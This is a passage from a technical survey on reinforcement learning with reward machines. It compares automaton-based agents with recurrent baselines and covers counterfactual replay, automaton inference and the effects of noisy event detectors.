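The automaton agent had almost no prior knowledge of the task, so prior knowledge can't explain this gap. The gap could come from the form of the memory, which the training pushes towards a small number of distinct states. It could also come from how the memory is trained. Dewidar and Umili train it to predict rewards, while a standard recurrent agent trains its memory only through its policy and value estimates. Testing a recurrent network with the same reward-prediction training would show which explanation is right. If it did equally well, any recurrent agent could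 gain part of the apparent advantage of automata.

### How much the recurrent baseline can change

All these gaps depend on how good the recurrent agent is. The August 2026 study by Malegaonkar and colleagues shows how much a recurrent agent's results can vary with its network, exploration or reward, though the study has no automaton agent.

They trained five networks with memory and one without, using the same version of PPO and 10 random seeds. GRU and LSTM are older recurrent networks that use gates to control what they keep. RetNet and GatedDeltaNet are newer designs based on a simplified form of attention, and Mamba-2 is a state-space model. The table gives success rates in per cent.

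| Network | Cue task | Hidden path | Hidden path with novelty bonus | Hidden path with progress reward | Ten symbols in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 50 | 14 | 18 | 31 | 90 |
| LSTM | 50 | 14 | 17 | 26 | 91 |
| RetNet | 49 | 16 | 56 | 75 | 0 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 76 | 17 | 63 | 67 | 33 |
| Mamba-2 | 86 | 20 | 34 | 44 | 1 |
| No memory | 35 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The hidden path is the invisible path described earlier. A wrong step sends the agent back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode.

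The novelty bonus in the table is E3B, which rewards observations that differ from earlier ones in the same episode. If φ(o) is a list of features of observation o, the bonus is φ(o)ᵀC⁻¹φ(o), where C is the sum of φφᵀ over the episode's earlier observations, plus a small constant on the diagonal. If each cell had its own feature and the constant were 1, the agent would get 1 for its first visit to a cell, 1/2 for its second and 1/3 for its third. In these grids, E3B works roughly like this bonus based on visit counts.

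Without the bonus, the five memory networks look almost equally bad on the hidden path. With it, GatedDeltaNet succeeds in 63 per cent of episodes and the LSTM in 17. If an agent with an automaton that tracked the path succeeded in 95 per cent, it would lead an LSTM without the bonus by 81 percentage points, but GatedDeltaNet with the bonus by only 32. The size of the gap therefore depends on which recurrent agent is used and whether it gets the bonus.

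No network is best on every task. Mamba-2 does best on the cue task without a bonus but almost always fails to repeat ten symbols in reverse, where GRU and LSTM do well. The comparisons with the rooms and the moving balls used only an LSTM, which may be a strong baseline for one task and a weak one for another. Performance also depends on how much the agent can see. When Malegaonkar and colleagues widened the agent's view in the cue task from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 cells, the LSTM's success rate without a bonus rose from 50 to 76 per cent.

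The progress reward, which gives 0.1 for moving forward along the hidden path, helped all five memory networks. This result matters most for the comparison with automata because automaton-based shaping can likewise reward the agent for reaching the next stage of a task, so it might also help a recurrent agent learn what to remember. If so, when an experiment gives shaping only to the automaton agent, some of that agent's advantage may come from a reward that a recurrent agent could also have used.

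More frequent reward isn't enough by itself. Malegaonkar and colleagues also tested a reward that arrived about as often, but only when the agent re-entered cells it already knew. The success rates of all five memory networks fell to between 2 and 7 per cent. Combining aids can also hurt performance. Adding E3B to the progress reward reduced RetNet's success rate from 75 to 61 per cent and the LSTM's from 26 to 18. Finding the strongest recurrent baseline therefore requires testing different combinations, since an agent with every available aid may do worse than an agent with only the right aid.

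Malegaonkar and colleagues varied the bonus size tenfold, though they didn't tune each network separately. A larger bonus made the RetNet better and the GRU slightly worse, so too small a bonus doesn't explain the GRU's poor result on the hidden path.

### Tuning the recurrent agent

*Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2022) examines the effect of tuning on recurrent agents in POMDPs, which are MDPs where the agent doesn't see the full state. Earlier papers had reported that ordinary recurrent agents did worse than methods designed for particular kinds of hidden information. Ni and colleagues tuned a recurrent agent more carefully and tested it on 21 environments from those papers. On 18 of them, it learned faster than the specialised methods and performed better by the end of training.

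The choices that mattered were fairly ordinary: whether the actor and the critic had separate recurrent networks or shared one, which underlying learner was used, how much history was used in training, and whether the agent saw its past actions and rewards. Their agent used separate networks. None of the specialised methods used a reward machine, so the result doesn't show that a tuned recurrent agent would match an automaton agent. Still, it means that a recurrent baseline's failure is weak evidence about recurrent agents in general unless the experimenter has tried choices like these.

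Their agent also makes it easier to compare methods using the same learning algorithm. It runs on off-policy algorithms such as TD3 and SAC, and Sun and Lespérance have already added CRM to these. An experimenter could therefore run a recurrent agent, a product baseline and a CRM agent all on SAC, without having to pair the LSTM with PPO.

Later work has also tested transformers, which use stored past observations instead of compressing them into one hidden state as a GRU does. In *Memory Gym* (Pleines et al., 2025), a transformer did better than a GRU on some tasks of limited length, but the GRU did clearly better on all the endless versions.

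Long tasks usually require an agent both to remember observations from long ago and to work out which earlier action led to a later reward, which is called credit assignment. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Ma and colleagues, 2023) separated these two problems. Its transformer agents could use observations from 1,500 steps earlier, but they were no better at long-term credit assignment.

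In the coffee task, an agent on its way to the office has to remember that it has coffee, and an agent that has just delivered coffee has to learn that fetching it was worthwhile. A transformer might close much of the gap between a recurrent agent and the product baseline, because the baseline's main advantage is its memory. It would probably do less to close the gap between the product baseline and HRM, which gives the agent a bonus as soon as it fetches the coffee.

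## Can an agent use these methods without being given the automaton?

A recurrent agent already has something like the automaton's transition function. Its memory update, h′ = f(h, a, s′), can be applied to any hidden state h in its replay buffer. The agent could therefore replay a step from a different hidden state, much as CRM replays it from a different automaton state.

Suppose the agent steps from (4,5) into the office without coffee, and its buffer contains a hidden state h̄ from an earlier episode in which it stood at (4,5) with coffee. The agent can compute the memory that would have followed h̄, but not the reward. The environment gave a reward of 0 for the actual history, while the history behind h̄ would have earned 1. CRM gets that counterfactual reward from δᵣ.

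The hidden state h̄ also has to be consistent with the agent's location. CRM can pair any automaton state with any cell, and in a table the impossible pairs do no harm. But a hidden state usually contains traces of where the agent has just been. If h̄ comes from the other side of the building, the copied experience describes an agent that jumped across the building, and training on such copies changes weights the network needs for real situations.

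The agent can solve this by taking h̄ only from moments when it was in the same environment state s, provided that s and a determine the movement probabilities. In a continuous space, exact matches almost never occur. If the agent sees only part of the environment, different states can produce the same observation, so the agent might combine a memory of a cookie in the blue room with a step in which it found the cookie in the green one. Stored hidden states also go out of date as the network trains, and recomputing them means rerunning the network over the earlier part of each episode.

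### Asking what another history would have earned

In some tasks, a program computes the reward from the log of an episode, and the agent can run that program on any log. The agent can then add a new step from state s to each stored history that ends in s, and run the program on the result. If 100 stored histories end at (4,5), and the agent holds coffee at the end of three of them, a single step from there into the office gives 100 copies of the step, three of which have reward 1. CRM gets the same information from two copies, one with coffee and one without. It also gets it sooner, because it can make the copy with coffee before the agent has ever held any. An agent that relies on the reward program must first find the coffee machine, though it doesn't have to deliver the coffee.

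Queries can also identify histories that belong to the same automaton state, meaning that every continuation earns the same rewards after each of them. Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) builds an automaton by asking about chosen sequences and requesting a counterexample to each candidate automaton. Toro Icarte and colleagues list several adaptations of L* to reward machines. An agent that can query the reward on arbitrary histories is therefore close to having the automaton.

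Without queries, the agent could train a model to predict the reward from h and the current step. Until the first delivery, every reward in the model's training data is 0, so the copies add nothing. After that, the model helps only if it has learned that the reward depends on h. If three of the first 100 visits to the office were deliveries, a model that doesn't use h will predict about 0.03 for every visit, and its copies will lower the value of delivering coffee from 1 towards 0.03.

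Hindsight relabelling of whole trajectories keeps an agent's memory consistent with what really happened. If an agent that takes instructions was told to deliver coffee but delivered mail, it can store the episode again under the instruction "deliver mail" and recompute its hidden states from the start. But this needs a reward for the new instruction, and it helps only agents that learn several tasks. An agent with one task still doesn't find out what reward its walk to the office would have earned if it had been carrying coffee.

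### A critic that sees the automaton state

Sometimes the automaton is available during training but not afterwards, for example because the event detectors work only in a simulator. In an actor-critic agent, the critic can then receive the automaton state as input while the actor receives only h, since the critic is discarded after training.

The critic can learn from counterfactual copies because it is an ordinary value function over s, u and a. The actor can't, because it needs a hidden state for each copy, but it benefits from the critic's values on real steps. At (4,6), an accurate critic assigns 0.73 to left and 0.59 to down without coffee, and 0.73 to left and 0.9 to down with it. These values give the actor a training signal to distinguish the two cases every time it passes through the cell, whether or not it then delivers anything.

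These are the values of the best policy. The current actor's values are harder for a critic to estimate, because the actor's next moves depend on h. If the actor loses track of its coffee in half of all episodes, a single value for "at (4,5), with coffee" averages over episodes where it will deliver the coffee and episodes where it will turn back. Giving the critic h as well as u removes this error.

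Information available only during training can also be used to train the agent's memory directly. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses correct event labels to train a recurrent network to estimate the automaton state. The agent does not need these labels after training.

### Inferring the automaton

An agent with event detectors but no automaton can infer one while it learns to act. Xu and colleagues (2020) do this with JIRP, a method that uses a solver for logical constraints.

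1. The agent starts with a trivial machine, trains on it and records the events and rewards of each episode.
2. If an episode's rewards differ from the machine's output, the agent adds the episode to a list of counterexamples.
3. A solver looks for a one-state machine that reproduces every episode on the list, then a two-state machine, and so on.
4. The agent continues with the first machine that fits.

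In the coffee task, the first machine always outputs a reward of 0. This is correct when the agent walks to the office without coffee, so the first counterexample is an episode in which it delivers coffee. The smallest machine that reproduces this episode has one state and outputs 1 when the agent enters the office. The agent then learns to go straight to the office and receives 0, which gives it a second counterexample. A one-state machine can't output both 0 and 1 for the same event, so the solver tries two states, and the coffee automaton fits both episodes.

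The agent found the mistake because it acted on the wrong automaton. If the only way to the office led past the coffee machine, the agent would never find the mistake. The one-state automaton would correctly predict every reward the agent could receive, but without a separate stage for coffee, it would provide no option for getting coffee and no shaping reward for doing so.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use a similar loop in their method ISA, with an inductive logic programming system as the solver. The solver learns an automaton with an accepting and a rejecting state from episodes marked as ending in success, failure or neither. ISA keeps the number of states minimal, and the resulting policies get about the same average reward as policies trained with a handcrafted automaton.

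### What the learning costs

An agent can use a machine for counterfactual updates, options and shaping as soon as it has one. JIRP uses QRM, and Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested both QRM and options. But an agent that infers its machine from rewards or successes has no useful machine until it has completed the first delivery by chance, as the product baseline must. These methods can reduce the number of samples it needs only after that, so they help least on tasks where the first success is the hardest part.

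Toro Icarte and colleagues choose the machine that best narrows down what can happen next, so they don't have to wait for a reward. For each step in the data, they count the different sets of events that have followed the same automaton state and current events, and they minimise the sum of the logarithms of these counts. In the cookie domain, an agent in the hallway may next enter the orange room, or the blue or green room with or without a cookie. With a one-state machine, all five outcomes can follow, so a step from the hallway adds log 5 = 1.61 to the sum. If the machine has a state for "no cookie", only three outcomes can follow from that state, and the step adds log 3 = 1.10.

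This objective doesn't provide the rewards for counterfactual copies, so Toro Icarte and colleagues estimate them by averaging the rewards observed for each automaton state and set of events. The estimate is 0 for a combination that has never occurred, so the copies contain no reward for eating a cookie until the agent has eaten one.

The 200,000 initial random steps exceed the total tabular QRM needed to learn coffee and mail with a known automaton on Trapasso and colleagues' smallest map, though the partially observable rooms are a harder setting. Revising the machine takes more steps. If an event occurs that the machine didn't allow for, the agent searches again, and if it finds a better machine, it discards its policy and starts over. JIRP avoids some of this relearning by transferring value estimates from the old machine to the new one.

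The search can be quick. In the cookie domain, a million random steps compress to about 49,000 changes of events, and a local search on 62 processor threads found a machine in under two and a half minutes. If each environment step is slow, as on a physical robot, the warm-up and the restarts matter far more than the search time.

### Random rewards and learned events

Exact inference fails if rewards are random. Suppose each delivery earns a reward between 0.9 and 1.1. Two episodes with the same events may end with rewards of 0.95 and 1.04, and no deterministic machine can output both. If the events differ slightly, a machine may fit both episodes, but only by adding states that record noise.

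*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) lets each transition output a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number. The agent uses a known bound on the noise, here 0.1, and accepts a machine if every observed reward lies within that bound of the machine's mean. A mean of 1 then fits the rewards from both deliveries. Machines with the same mean rewards have the same optimal policies, so the agent doesn't need to learn the distributions exactly. QRM also still converges when its copies use sampled rewards.

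The method can confuse two rewards when one varies much more than the other. If one event gives a reward between 0.1 and 0.2 and another gives one between 0 and 1, the noise bound has to be 0.5. A mean of 0.5 then fits both events, although the first event's average reward is only 0.15. Corazza and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. In two case studies, their method did better than inference that ignores the noise and better than a simpler method that tries to average it out.

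Dewidar and Umili go further and learn the events together with the automaton. Their network holds a score for each possible transition, divides the scores by a temperature and converts them to probabilities. With scores of 2 and 1 for two possible next states, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, while a temperature of 0.1 gives the first state more than 0.9999. At low temperatures, the network is therefore nearly a finite automaton. The agent retrains the network at regular intervals on recorded episodes.

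A network like this could supply much of what the recurrent agent described at the start of this section lacked, since it has a short list of memory states and predicts a reward from each. Dewidar and Umili don't use it to make counterfactual copies of experience, and their on-policy learner couldn't use such copies directly. Even with an off-policy learner, the copies would contain no reward for success until the agent had succeeded. Retraining the network could also change what a memory state stands for, which would make the values already learned for that state wrong.

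### A detector with 5 per cent false events

All of these agents, apart from Dewidar and Umili's, depend on event detectors that someone else provides. Suppose the coffee detector always reports a real coffee machine but also reports coffee on 5 per cent of other steps. In a building with 108 cells and two coffee machines, an agent equally likely to be in any cell gets a true report on 1.9 per cent of steps and a false one on 4.9 per cent, so only 27 per cent of reports are right. In 20 steps without reaching a machine, the agent has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one false report. After a false report, it goes to the office without coffee, and it can't correct its memory for the rest of the episode because the coffee automaton has no edge from u₁ back to u₀.

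With CRM, the agent may even learn to rely on false reports. Put it next to the office without coffee, eight steps from the nearest machine, with γ = 0.9. Fetching and delivering coffee takes 17 steps and is worth 0.9¹⁶ = 0.19, or 0.28 if the agent turns back whenever a false report comes early. It could instead bump into a wall until the detector reports coffee and then step into the office. According to the machine, this has the value

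V = 0.9 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × V) = 0.31.

CRM takes both the reward and the next automaton state from the machine, so the agent learns to wait by the wall even though the environment gives no reward for waiting there.

If a product baseline trains on the environment's own rewards, every empty-handed delivery earns 0 and lowers the value of entering the office in u₁. Using the true reward for the real step wouldn't fully solve the problem for CRM, because whenever the agent enters the office in u₀, the copy for u₁ still has a reward of 1.

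A false coffee report affects only the copy for u₀, because the automaton ignores coffee in u₁. A false report of a broken decoration is worse, because it ends the task in every automaton state. With a learning rate of 0.5, one such report halves the value of the move in all of them, causing four wrong updates in the coffee-and-mail task. Having more copies doesn't average out the error, because they all come from the same false report.

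Shaping is safer, because a wrong machine or detector can misdirect early learning but can't change which policies are best. Suppose the potential is 0 without coffee and 0.5 with it, and the detector falsely reports coffee on the first step. The agent receives 0.45, then loses 0.05 on each of the next two steps and 0.5 when the episode ends on the fourth. After discounting, the total is 0.45 − 0.045 − 0.0405 − 0.3645 = 0. The shaping rewards cancel no matter what caused the automaton state to change, as long as the potential is zero at the end. However, shaping preserves the best policies only for the reward it is added to, so if the wrong machine also supplies the task reward, those policies are best for the wrong task.

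### Learning with noisy labels

Prob-IRM, the method in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, keeps a probability for each automaton state, as neural reward machines do, but also learns the reward machine. In the paper's example, the coffee sensor is right 99 per cent of the time whether or not there is coffee, and there are again two coffee machines in 108 cells. One detection of coffee raises the probability that the agent has coffee from almost 0 to 0.65.

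This calculation treats every report as new evidence. If the agent stays in the same cell and gets the same report twice more, the probability rises to 0.88 and then 0.96, although the agent has learned nothing new. This error had little practical effect in the experiments.

To infer a machine, Prob-IRM draws ten possible event sequences from the probabilities in each episode and gives each distinct sequence a weight. The solver may leave low-weight sequences unexplained if that allows a simpler machine, whereas ISA must explain every sequence, including those that contain sensor errors. Prob-IRM considers a new machine when the old one fits poorly on average, roughly when it gives the true outcome of an episode less than a 55 per cent chance. It restarts the policy if it adopts the new machine.

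*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* tests this with PPO on three office tasks and three with coloured balls. In the main experiments, noise affects only the sensors for the first required event, with "confidence" levels of 100, 90 and 80 per cent. Prob-IRM usually took longer than an agent with a handcrafted machine but reached about the same final performance. The exception was a patrol of four locations at 80 per cent, where one difficult set of maps lowered the average. ISA did well on the office tasks without noise but much worse with it. A recurrent agent never solved the office tasks reliably.

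Confidence here means the probability that a report is right. With coffee as rare as in the paper's example, 80 per cent confidence corresponds to false reports on about 0.5 per cent of steps, a tenth of the rate in the calculation above. Even so, agents at this confidence did well only on sequences of up to three locations. They did worse on four and very badly on five. A sampled sequence keeps each reported event with probability 0.8, so only a third of samples contain all five.

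These results concern memory and shaping, since PPO can't use counterfactual copies directly. The shaping reward uses the average potential over the possible automaton states, and agents learned the coffee task faster with it. The paper attributes the speedup to rewards for partial progress. But the potential is based on the shortest path to acceptance, so it gives no credit for fetching coffee if the machine has a direct edge from the start to acceptance, as the paper's example machine does. The potential is also 4 at acceptance and a very large negative number at failure, so the guarantee about optimal policies doesn't apply. Some of the speedup may come from the extra penalty for failing, or the learned machines may have had a more useful structure than the example.

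A correct machine isn't always the best one when sensors are noisy. Prob-IRM did better than the handcrafted machine when the coffee, office and decoration sensors were all noisy. The handcrafted machine has a direct edge to acceptance, and small probabilities of taking it added up over an episode, which ended some episodes too early. These probabilities built up more slowly in the learned machine.

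Another test replaced the artificial sensors with classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. The average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. Neither the learned nor the handcrafted machine reached the best performance, but the learned one did only slightly worse than the handcrafted one, so most of the loss came from the detectors.

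Verginis and colleagues (2024) try to improve the detector itself. According to *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, their method treats likely events as certain, infers a machine with JIRP and updates its estimate of which events occur where. If that estimate changes a lot, inference starts again. The updates rely on repeated visits to the same states, which makes the method hard to use in continuous spaces.
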